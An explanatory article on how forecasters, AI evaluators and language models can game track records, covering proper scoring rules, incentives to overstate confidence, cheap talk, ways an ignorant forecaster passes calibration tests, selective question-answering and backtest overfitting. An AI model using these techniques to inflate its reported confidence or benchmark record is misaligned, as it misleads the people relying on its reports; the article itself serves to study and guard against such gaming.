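# How AI forecasters, evaluators and models can game their track records when predictions are unscored or cost nothing

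## What does it mean for a prediction to be scored or to carry a stake?

A track record is a set of past claims together with how they turned out. In artificial intelligence, forecasters, evaluators and models can all have one. Forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when, for instance that a model will reach a certain score on a benchmark (a standard test) by December. Evaluators test existing systems. Some evaluators are red-teamers, who search an AI system for failures before or after release. Their findings often reach the public in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. A language model will put a percentage on its own answer if a user asks for one, and this self-report can be right or wrong like any other claim. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example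 of a coding agent that declares itself "92% confident" in a change before making it.

Most readers use an evaluator's claim as a prediction, even though it is worded as a statement about the present. If a red team finds no way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, the result matters because readers infer that nobody else will find a way next month.

A good track record is evidence of skill only if failures were as likely to enter it as successes and if whoever made the claims had some reason to say what they believed. An arrangement can meet one of these conditions without the other.

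### Scored, costly, both or neither

A prediction is scored if somebody checks it against the outcome by a rule fixed in advance. The rule must cover both resolution (deciding, under stated criteria, whether the predicted event happened) and how many points each forecast then earns. A prediction carries a stake if its author could lose something, such as money, a prize, a job or standing, if it proves wrong. A prediction can be scored, carry a stake, do both or do neither, though people tend to conflate the two under the word "accountability".

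Predictions in a forecasting tournament with prizes are scored and carry a stake. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) discusses a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, held on the forecasting site Metaculus. A bad forecast cost its author a share of the money, though contests with prizes bring distortions of their own.

Other forecasts are scored but carry no stake. In 2025 the AI Digest ran a survey in which people predicted that year's AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* later compared the answers with what happened. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care. A respondent who got revenue wrong lost nothing by it. The same is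 true of a model that does badly on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test that asks models for an answer and the probability that it is right, then scores the probability.

A claim can carry a stake without being scored. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes stock analysts whose brokerage firms also do underwriting for the companies they rate. That business relationship pushes the analysts to recommend the stock, but their pay and future reputation depend partly on being accurate. A bad call can therefore hurt an analyst even if nobody scores it by a fixed rule. Similarly, a red-teamer who clears a model that then fails in public may lose the next contract.

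Many claims are not scored and carry no stake. For example, a podcast guest says that AI will "soon" do most office work. Or a coding agent gives 92% confidence in a change, the user accepts it, and nobody records the number.

### The Brier score, and why it favours honesty

The best-known scoring rule, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system". It was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored by squared error. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores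 are better, ranging from 0 for being certain and right every time to 1 for being certain and wrong every time.

Brier added the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores are double the modern ones. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21.

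Why can't a forecaster play this system? Suppose she believes the probability is p and reports q. With probability p the event happens and her loss is (1−q)². Otherwise her loss is q². Her expected loss is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²

which multiplies out to q² − 2pq + p, or

(q−p)² + p(1−p).

The second term does not depend on what she reports. The first is a square, so it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. She therefore minimizes her expected loss by reporting exactly what she believes. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

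Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if she expects a worse score from any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper, but some sensible-looking rules are not. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a loss of 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better under this rule by rounding her beliefs to certainty.

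The logarithmic score, the other common proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to Good in 1952. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. Giving 0% to something that then happens brings a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

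Calibration, which is different from a good score, means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Formal tests, such as the one in Pomatto's lectures, *Calibration and Approachability*, sort forecasts into narrow bands and compare each band with how often the event followed. Brier did a rough version for 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so those forecasters were overconfident at the top of the range. But calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Pomatto's lectures also include a proof that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test.

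### What a stake does

A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honest reporting only if the forecaster's report affects nothing else she cares about. In practice, confident people get invited back, and a developer may sell more of a product that sounds confident. A simple example using the Brier score can show what happens when such incentives are present.

Let the forecaster gain b·q from reporting q, so that sounding more confident always pays a little more, and let her lose k times the Brier loss. The number k measures how much being wrong hurts. Her expected payoff is

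b·q − k[(q−p)² + p(1−p)].

Raising q slightly brings in b and costs 2k(q−p). She stops where the two are equal:

q = p + b/(2k), capped at 1.

Lovén and colleagues derive the general version, in which the reported confidence shifts by the gain from a higher report divided by twice the weight on the Brier score. For a forecaster who believes 30% and has b = 1, the results are these:

| Weight on being wrong (k) | Best report | Expected Brier loss |
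|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.460 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 |

With k = 50 the exaggeration is too small to notice. With k = 1 she reports 80% when she believes 30%. With k = 0 nothing limits the exaggeration, so she claims certainty. The scoring rule is the same in every row, and anyone who looked up her score in the last row could see that she does badly, but the bad score has no consequences for her.

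The same algebra shows how scoring and stakes combine. Suppose a wrong forecast carries a penalty of weight 50 when checked, but only one forecast in fifty is checked. If the forecaster cares only about averages, her effective k is 1, and she reports 80%, just as she would if every forecast were checked and the penalty had weight 1.

The sign of b determines the direction of the distortion. A red-teamer who gains from sounding alarmed about a model will overstate the danger, and one who wants repeat business from the developer may understate it. If b is zero, any positive k is enough for honesty. None of this requires bad faith. If conference organisers prefer confident speakers, the public will hear mostly from people whose sincere estimates run high.

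*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a version in which the forecaster gains from the decision that the forecast informs. A mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance of rain passes some threshold, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. With a threshold of 50% and the Brier penalty above with k = 5, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% has to raise the report by 0.2, which adds 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 to the expected penalty. Lying is worthwhile if the favour to the owner is worth more than that. A forecaster who believes 10% has to raise the report by 0.4, which adds 0.8. The temptation to lie is therefore strongest when the forecaster's belief is close to the threshold, where a lie does the mayor little harm because the mayor is nearly indifferent between the two venues. A tester whose probability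 decides whether a model gets released is in the forecaster's position, but a lie near the threshold can do more harm if the developer set the threshold badly.

Boutilier proposes deducting from the expert's payment whatever she gains from the decision, so that only a proper score remains, but those gains are hard to know. If the decision-maker knows each of her possible gains to within δ, the expert can profit by at most 2δ from misreporting. Her misreport will also be smaller if her expected score falls more steeply as her report moves away from her true belief.

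A forecaster who cares only about her score may still misreport her probability if she prefers to receive the score early. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) uses the example of a series of matches that one player, Alice, can win as early as the second match. A forecaster who discounts later scores puts extra weight on that early ending, and so overstates Alice's chances. Many questions about AI can also resolve early in only one direction. For example, "Will a model pass this test before 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only at the deadline. If a forecaster believes the chance of yes is 30%, but gives the score from a yes 1.5 times as much weight as the score from a no, her best report is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.70), or about 39%.

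It is less clear what a stake could be for a model, but one candidate is the reward in training, which shapes later behaviour. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the stated confidence. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if given at 90% confidence and −0.01 if given at 10%. Just telling a model about a penalty seems to do much less. In the experiments of *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' stated confidence did not drop as the announced penalty for wrong answers rose. An honest probability shouldn't change with the penalty, so this alone is no sign of dishonesty. But the models also did not start declining questions they were likely to get wrong, which is better evidence that the announced penalty had little effect.

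### Costless does not mean worthless

A claim with no score or stake may still carry information. The bottom row of the table suggests otherwise, but the derivation assumed a forecaster who always gains from a higher number and an audience that takes every number at face value.

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean plain conversation that is non-binding and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff (Aumann and Hart, 2003, *Long Cheap Talk*). If the speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can tell the truth and the listener can believe it. If their interests are completely opposed, talking achieves nothing (lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare). Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when their interests partly coincide, the speaker will reveal a range that contains the true value, but not the exact value. The more closely their interests align,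 the more the listener can learn.

For example, suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to act on exactly that number, and the speaker would like the listener to go 0.1 higher. The listener can't trust an exact report, knowing that the speaker would inflate it. But the listener can believe a report of "low" for anything under 0.3 or "high" for anything over it. On hearing "low", the listener picks 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high", 0.65. A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 would like the listener to pick 0.4, which is equally far from both, so speakers who see a lower number prefer to say "low" and those who see a higher one prefer to say "high". If the speaker wanted the listener to go only 0.05 higher, three ranges would be possible; at 0.25 or more, no message would carry any information. So if a tester wants a developer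 to be slightly more careful than the developer would like, the developer may have reason to believe "serious concern" but not "37%".

Kartik's model adds a stake to Crawford and Sobel's set-up, in the form of a penalty for misstatement scaled by a number he also calls k. When k is zero, the model is cheap talk. As k grows very large, speakers come close to telling the truth. In between, nearly everyone exaggerates, and the listener, knowing this, discounts every claim, including the honest ones. If everyone else says 80% when they mean 60%, the listener takes an honest 60% to mean 40%. The speakers with the strongest cases also all make the same maximal claim, so the listener can't tell them apart. Discounting works only if the audience knows roughly how strong the speaker's motive to exaggerate is, and readers of a system card or a podcast transcript often don't know that.

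The size of a bet can indicate how reliable a prediction is even when the money is pretend. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three language models predicted whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they said only yes or no. In the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins of an invented currency on each prediction. Betting made little difference to accuracy, which was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a gap that was not statistically significant. But larger bets were right more often. Of 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, 168 were right, compared with 74% of bets of up to 1,000 coins. The models had nothing real to lose, and apparently little to gain by overstating their confidence. The models in the first condition had no way to express confidence, so simply asking for a probability might have worked just as well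 as the coins.

Real-money markets go further and make the loss real.

### Five ways to distort a record

A record can mislead even when every forecast in it is accurate and scored by a proper rule, because the rule governs only the number a forecaster gives to a question she has already decided to answer. Five other choices can distort the record.

Forecasters can game their track records through timing, wording and revision. A forecaster who waits until an outcome is nearly settled can get an excellent score with very little foresight. One who predicts that AI will "transform" an industry can decide later what would have counted. Revising a forecast as news comes in is good practice, but a forecaster can then present the last version as if it were the whole record.

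Selection is the choice of which questions to answer or which results to show. Under the Brier score, even a forecaster who knows the true probability q of an event expects a loss of q(1−q), which is largest for the most uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants to keep an average score of 0.09 should therefore skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, however well she understands it. All the questions in the AI Futures Project's survey for 2026 are optional, so respondents can choose which to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. *ConfidenceBench* prevents one form of selection by counting a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions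 look better than they are.

Repeated attempts can also produce a good score by luck. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, compares AI systems with a mark set by Superforecasters, the company Good Judgment's name for its best human forecasters. Several systems take the test every two weeks. A respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If each attempt had a 5% chance of a lucky pass, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one pass in twenty attempts would be 64%.

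## Can someone who knows nothing pass a test of forecasting skill?

Often, yes, and calibration is among the easiest tests to pass, as the forecaster who always says 30% showed.

Forecasters usually present their calibration as a chart. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) plots how often the event happened in each bin of forecasts (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) against the middle of the bin. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. The forecaster who always says 30% has only one point, but it also lies close to the diagonal.

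### Calibration and sorting

The Brier score does separate this forecaster from a good one. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group together all the days with the same forecast. Let group k contain nₖ of the N days, let fₖ be the forecast on those days and oₖ the share of them on which it rained, and let r be the share of rainy days overall. Then

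reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − r)²

uncertainty = r(1 − r).

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. Resolution measures how much the groups' rates differ from the overall rate, or how well the forecaster has sorted wet days from dry ones, so higher is better. This sense of "resolution" is unrelated to the ruling on whether a predicted event happened.

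Here are four forecasters in a place where it rains on 30% of days:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% on a third of days and 15% on the rest, and is calibrated | 0 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 0.165 |
| Says 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

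The forecaster who says 80% and 20% has the worst calibration chart of the four, but she sorts the days perfectly, so anyone who noticed the pattern could tell tomorrow's weather from her forecasts.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that someone who knows nothing about weather can repair a forecaster's calibration. Whenever she gives a forecast, a clerk replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she gave the same forecast. In the long run, whatever the weather, this removes the calibration error from her Brier score and keeps the benefit of how she sorted days by their chance of rain. The clerk cannot do that sorting, so it is where expertise shows. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

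### Staying calibrated whatever happens

The forecaster who always says 30% does at least know how often it rains. It turns out that she can do without even that.

Suppose a tester checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple way to pass. The forecaster says 0% whenever her forecasts so far have been too high on average, 100% whenever they have been too low, and 50% when they have been exactly right. Whatever the weather, the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of rain shrinks towards zero. But her forecasts are very poor. If each day's rain were a coin toss, their Brier score would be about 0.5, much worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every day.

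A real calibration test is harder to pass because it checks each forecast value separately. If the forecaster follows a predictable rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could always ensure she fails by making it rain when she gives a chance of rain below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that she can pass if she is allowed to randomise. This holds even if the opponent knows her rule and all her past forecasts, as long as he cannot foresee today's random choice.

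Pomatto's lectures contain a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. With such coarse forecasts, calibration means that it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. Say that the forecaster has given 25% on 60 days and it rained on 36 of them, 6 more than half. Call this the excess. She has given 75% on 40 days and it rained on 16, 4 fewer than half. Call this the shortfall. Her rule is:

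- If there is no shortfall, say 75%.
- If there is no excess, say 25%.
- If there are both, say 25% with probability shortfall/(shortfall + excess), and otherwise 75%.

In the example she says 25% with probability 0.4 and 75% with probability 0.6. If it rains, there is a 40% chance that the excess of 6 grows by half a day and a 60% chance that the shortfall of 4 shrinks by half a day. Weighted by the sizes of the excess and the shortfall, the two effects cancel, since 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4. If it stays dry, both effects change sign and cancel again, so the sum of the squares of the excess and the shortfall grows by at most a quarter per day on average. After 10,000 days this sum averages at most 2,500, so each error is typically no more than 50 days, or 0.5% of the record, even though the forecaster has looked only at her own past results.

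### Why a harder test does not help

A stricter calibration test catches some forecasters who know nothing, but others can still pass. Suppose the weather repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and on even days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so a tester who checked those days would catch her. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), uses this example and then reports that adding such checks does not solve the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can stay calibrated on every subset of days that any computer program could pick out in this way.

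Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a result that covers any pass-or-fail test based on the forecasts and outcomes over a fixed number of days, not only tests of calibration. If an expert who announces the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows nothing can also pass with a probability of 95%, or as close to it as she likes, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

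The proof depends on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games between two players with finitely many moves. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets out the argument for calibration, and it works in the same way for other tests:

1. Treat the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary rainmaker, who chooses the weather and wants her to fail. His plan may involve chance, such as an 80% probability of rain after each dry day.
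2. Suppose that she knew his plan, though not how the chance events in it would turn out. She could announce the true probability every day. That would make her an expert, and experts pass 95% of the time.
3. So for every plan that the rainmaker could adopt, she has a reply that passes 95% of the time.
4. By the minimax theorem, there is then a single random mixture of replies that does as well against every plan. She can draw her forecasts from that mixture without knowing which plan he has chosen.

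The last step is valid because both players can randomise. Reasoning of this form can otherwise fail. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. If she knows the other player's plan, she can win at least half the time by showing the side he is more likely to show. If she doesn't know his plan, she can still expect to win half the time by tossing her coin, whereas always showing the same side would not guarantee this.

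Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and 8,000 days for five. Foster and Vohra's original paper took seven years to appear, and Hart recalls that several journals turned it down on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

Later papers ruled out most of the remaining ways to catch an ignorant forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni dropped the fixed deadline and showed that an ignorant forecaster can still pass when the tester may collect data for as long as she likes and fail the forecaster at any point, provided that she uses only the forecasts made so far. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) showed the same for a tester who waits for an infinite record and judges it by any rule in a very broad mathematical class, the Borel functions.

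Penalizing forecasters who fail the test does not screen out the ignorant either. Suppose a forecaster receives 1 for taking part and loses 10 if she fails, and experts fail at most 5% of the time. An expert's expected penalty is at most 0.5, which is less than the 1 she receives, so she accepts. But an ignorant forecaster can also hold her chance of failure to about 5%, even in the worst case, so she accepts too. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that any terms good enough to attract every expert also attract a forecaster who knows nothing and judges the offer by its worst case. Raising the penalty does not help, because a penalty large enough to deter the ignorant forecaster would also deter some experts.

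### What the theorems leave open

These results apply to a pass-or-fail test of a single forecaster who knows how she will be tested and wants to pass even in the worst case. They do not show that ignorant forecasters get good scores.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of a test that a forecaster can almost always pass without knowing anything. The tester compares her with a benchmark, and passes her if her forecasts made the actual sequence of outcomes more probable than the benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is 50% every day for ten days, so that each of the 1,024 possible sequences has the same probability. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero, and gives the other 1,023 equal probabilities. She passes unless the sequence she picked is the one that occurs, and because she picked at random, her chance of passing is more than 99.9%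 whatever happens. Her record is unimpressive once the size of her wins and losses is counted. She wins by a factor of only about 1.001, and when she loses, she has given a probability of zero to what happened, for which the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty.

Nobody knows what Brier score should count as a pass. A forecaster who ignored every clue might score 0.21, but so might the best possible forecaster in a place where rain really is random. Foster and Vohra's survey concludes that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot establish that a single forecaster knows the truth.

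Even when a tester compares two forecasters, the result can depend on which proper scoring rule the tester picks. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that forecasts whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score are also calibrated under every other bounded proper rule. But a comparison of how well forecasters sort events can change with the rule. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, the first of whom does at least as well as the second under the Brier score but worse under another proper rule. A tester should therefore commit to a rule before seeing the results.

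The theorems are also mostly existence results. Minimax proofs show that a winning mixture of forecasts exists but not how to find it, which may be very hard. The survey describes a test by Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. The test runs quickly, but an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only if she could factor large numbers, which nobody is thought to be able to do efficiently. The forecaster must also know the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several, because Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy is safe against all tests.

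### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, designed a test that a forecaster who knows nothing cannot game. Instead of just making daily forecasts, the forecaster must submit a complete theory at the start, giving the probability of every outcome after every possible history.

Pomatto's lectures explain a simple version with swans. For each theory, the tester picks a number n large enough that, under the theory, there is less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are all white and a black one turns up later. She rejects the theory if that happens, so the true theory has less than a 5% chance of being rejected. Now suppose a bluffer draws her theory at random from some list. If the swans stay white past the largest n of any theory on the list and then a black one appears, the tester will reject whichever theory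 the bluffer drew.

This test guarantees only that the bluffer fails on some possible outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni say they do not claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail, and they do not confidently recommend using such tests. The test also depends on what the theory predicted for histories that never occurred. A forecaster who publishes one probability at a time about next year's AI models does not provide that information.

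Comparing several forecasters is more practical. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration, which groups periods by what all the forecasters said. Suppose one forecaster often gives a 40% chance of a rise in unemployment when another gives 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the disagreement continues, at least one forecaster must fail. A true expert passes with certainty in the long run, whatever the others do. A bluffer tested beside a true expert fails under all but a small set of possible truths, though "small" is meant topologically and does not mean improbable.

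Cross-calibration depends on forecasters actually disagreeing, so they must announce their numbers at the same time. Otherwise, a bluffer could copy the expert's number. If none of the forecasters is an expert, Feinberg and Stewart need a stricter version of the test to stop several bluffers from passing together, but that version fails some true experts. A crowd forecast can also replace the second forecaster, as a later section discusses.

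The tester can also make assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Suppose everyone agrees that rain is independent from day to day, with the same unknown chance each time. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, point out that the tester can then require the same forecast every day and check it against the long-run frequency of rain. An ignorant forecaster has to guess the chance of rain on the first day, and no way of guessing reliably passes the test for every possible chance.

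The situation changes if the tester assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of wet and dry days carries no information. Forecasters may then start out unsure of the chance of rain and adjust as the days go by, so an ignorant forecaster's learning looks like a legitimate theory. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite test that experts pass. With an infinite record, there is a test she cannot be sure of passing. This difference is strange because a long finite record is already enough to estimate the chance of rain as precisely as anyone could want.

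Pomatto explains when such assumptions are enough to make testing possible. An observer who doesn't know which permitted theory is right can spread her belief over all of them and forecast accordingly. Testing is possible exactly when, for some way of spreading her belief, her forecasts are far from those of every permitted theory. If the chance of rain is assumed to be constant, testing is possible because she adjusts her forecast every day and no permitted theory does. If the data are assumed only to be exchangeable, testing is impossible because her forecasts are a permitted theory. Where testing is possible, the tester can pass a forecaster only if the actual outcomes were more probable under the forecaster's predictions than under the observer's. The trick of ruling out one random sequence no longer works, because no permitted theory makes such forecasts.

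The drawback is that the tester rejects every forecaster whose theory falls outside the permitted set, even if the theory is right. For example, a tester who assumed that AI benchmark scores rise smoothly would fail a forecaster who correctly expected a jump.

### What a calibration chart is worth

Few people who publish a calibration chart have used a randomised algorithm to produce it, and most have made far too few forecasts for Hart's guarantee to apply. But there are easier ways to get a good chart. Suppose a forecaster gave 27 events a 70% chance, and 21 of them (78%) happened. If she also gives 70% to three events she knows will not happen, the rate becomes 21 out of 30, or exactly 70%. This improves her chart, but each of the three forecasts adds 0.49 to her total Brier loss, whereas an honest forecast of 0% would have added nothing.

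Small numbers of forecasts also make charts hard to read. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster has given 70% only ten times, there is about a 92% chance that five to nine of those events will happen. Luck may therefore explain why a point is on the diagonal or well off it.

A bad calibration chart based on many forecasts is more informative than a good one. Foster and Vohra's survey quotes results from Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political and economic predictions. Optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. However much these experts knew about their subjects, nobody should have taken their probabilities at face value.

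A good calibration chart supports taking a forecaster's numbers at face value, which is useful to anyone who has to act on them. Foster and Hart show that people who act on calibrated forecasts will not later find that they should have treated every "30%" as some other number, though they may still find that they should have listened to a better forecaster.

To show skill, a forecaster has to publish all her forecasts and their outcomes, so that readers can calculate how well she sorted the events. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easy method. Readers replace each forecast with the frequency with which events given that forecast happened, then subtract the resulting Brier score from the score for forecasting the overall frequency every time. The difference is her resolution in Murphy's sense. Readers need to group the forecasts into a few wide bins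 chosen in advance, because otherwise a forecaster who never gives the same number twice puts every event in its own group and gets perfect resolution without knowing anything. Her total Brier score is harder to inflate in this way, but it means little until somebody else has forecast the same questions.

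## Why do trading strategies that look good in simulation fail with real money?

The forecaster in the last section had to plan how to pass her test, but a trader can get an equally misleading record without a plan, by trying many strategies on the same past prices and keeping the one that did best. Testing a strategy on past data, as if someone had used it at the time, is called backtesting, and choosing a winner this way is called backtest overfitting. A failed backtest takes a few seconds of computer time, and usually nobody but the trader hears of it.

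Finance is a good place to study the problem because traders score most strategies by the same few numbers. Traders later use some of these strategies with real money, so researchers can compare the simulated results with the real ones.

### The best of many worthless strategies

The most common of these numbers is the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Excess return is what the strategy earns above a safe investment such as Treasury bills. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Gencay (2026) calculates in *What survives honest evaluation?* that a fund tracking the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.42 in 2007–2016 and 0.85 in 2017–2025.

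A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck moves the measured one. Over one year of data, the measured ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Over y years the standard deviation is 1/√y. Trying N worthless strategies is therefore like drawing N numbers from a bell curve and keeping the largest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for how large it will be on average, with one year of data:

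expected best ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here Z⁻¹(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For N = 10, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 1.28 and 1.79, and their weighted average is 1.57. The approximation is meant for large N and doesn't work for N = 1, where the expected ratio of a worthless strategy is zero.

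With y years of data, the expected best shrinks by a factor of √y. In this table every strategy is worthless:

| Strategies tried (N) | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best, 5 years of data | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The last column is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. It is the square of the one-year figure divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio the investor would find impressive (here 1). It is always less than 2 ln(N) divided by the same square, which is easier to calculate by hand. By this standard, an investor with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent strategies.

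After 45 tries, the best ratio among worthless strategies is 1 on average, but the chance that it reaches 1 is only about 44%, because a few very lucky searches pull the average up. Bailey and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a researcher who goes beyond 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1. The chance reaches 95% at about 235 tries. Still, a computer can run that many backtests in a morning, and seven yes-or-no settings are enough to define 128 strategies.

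Similar rules are not independent tries. A rule that buys on the tenth of each month will earn nearly the same as one that buys on the eleventh, so the two count as little more than one try. In one of the paper's examples, the authors generated four years of random daily prices and searched thousands of rules of this kind, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the size of loss that triggered a sale and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Thousands of independent tries would have produced a higher best ratio, but a significance test that didn't account for the search would have passed even this rule at the 1% level.

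*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) presents an online tool that runs the same kind of search, then tests the winning strategy on a second set of random prices. In 400 runs, the winners' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 on the first set and on zero on the second. Holding back part of the data for a final check helps only if the researcher uses it once. Someone who keeps testing new strategies on the held-back data will eventually find one that passes there too.

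Expected performance with real money can be below zero if a strategy's good runs tend to reverse, because a search that picks whatever has just done best will then tend to pick strategies that are about to lose money.

### Correcting for the search

If the number of tries is known, an investor can raise the bar to match. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, starts from the ratio that luck alone should have produced in a search of that size:

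SR₀ = √V × (expected best of N, from the formula above)

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried. It then measures how far the winner's ratio, SR, lies above this threshold:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Z[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)SR²/4) ]

T is the number of returns in the backtest, and both Sharpe ratios are per period, not per year. The square root in the denominator corrects for returns that do not follow a bell curve, using their skewness s (how lopsided they are) and kurtosis k (how often they are extreme). Z converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the usual threshold is 0.95. This number is a confidence level, like one minus a p-value, not the probability that the strategy works.

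Suppose a five-year backtest shows an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, with normally distributed returns and no more spread among the strategies tried than luck would produce. If it was the only strategy tried, the deflated ratio is above 0.999. For the same backtest, the deflated ratio is 0.96 if the strategy was the best of 10, which just passes, but it drops to 0.87 for the best of 45 and 0.54 for the best of 1,000.

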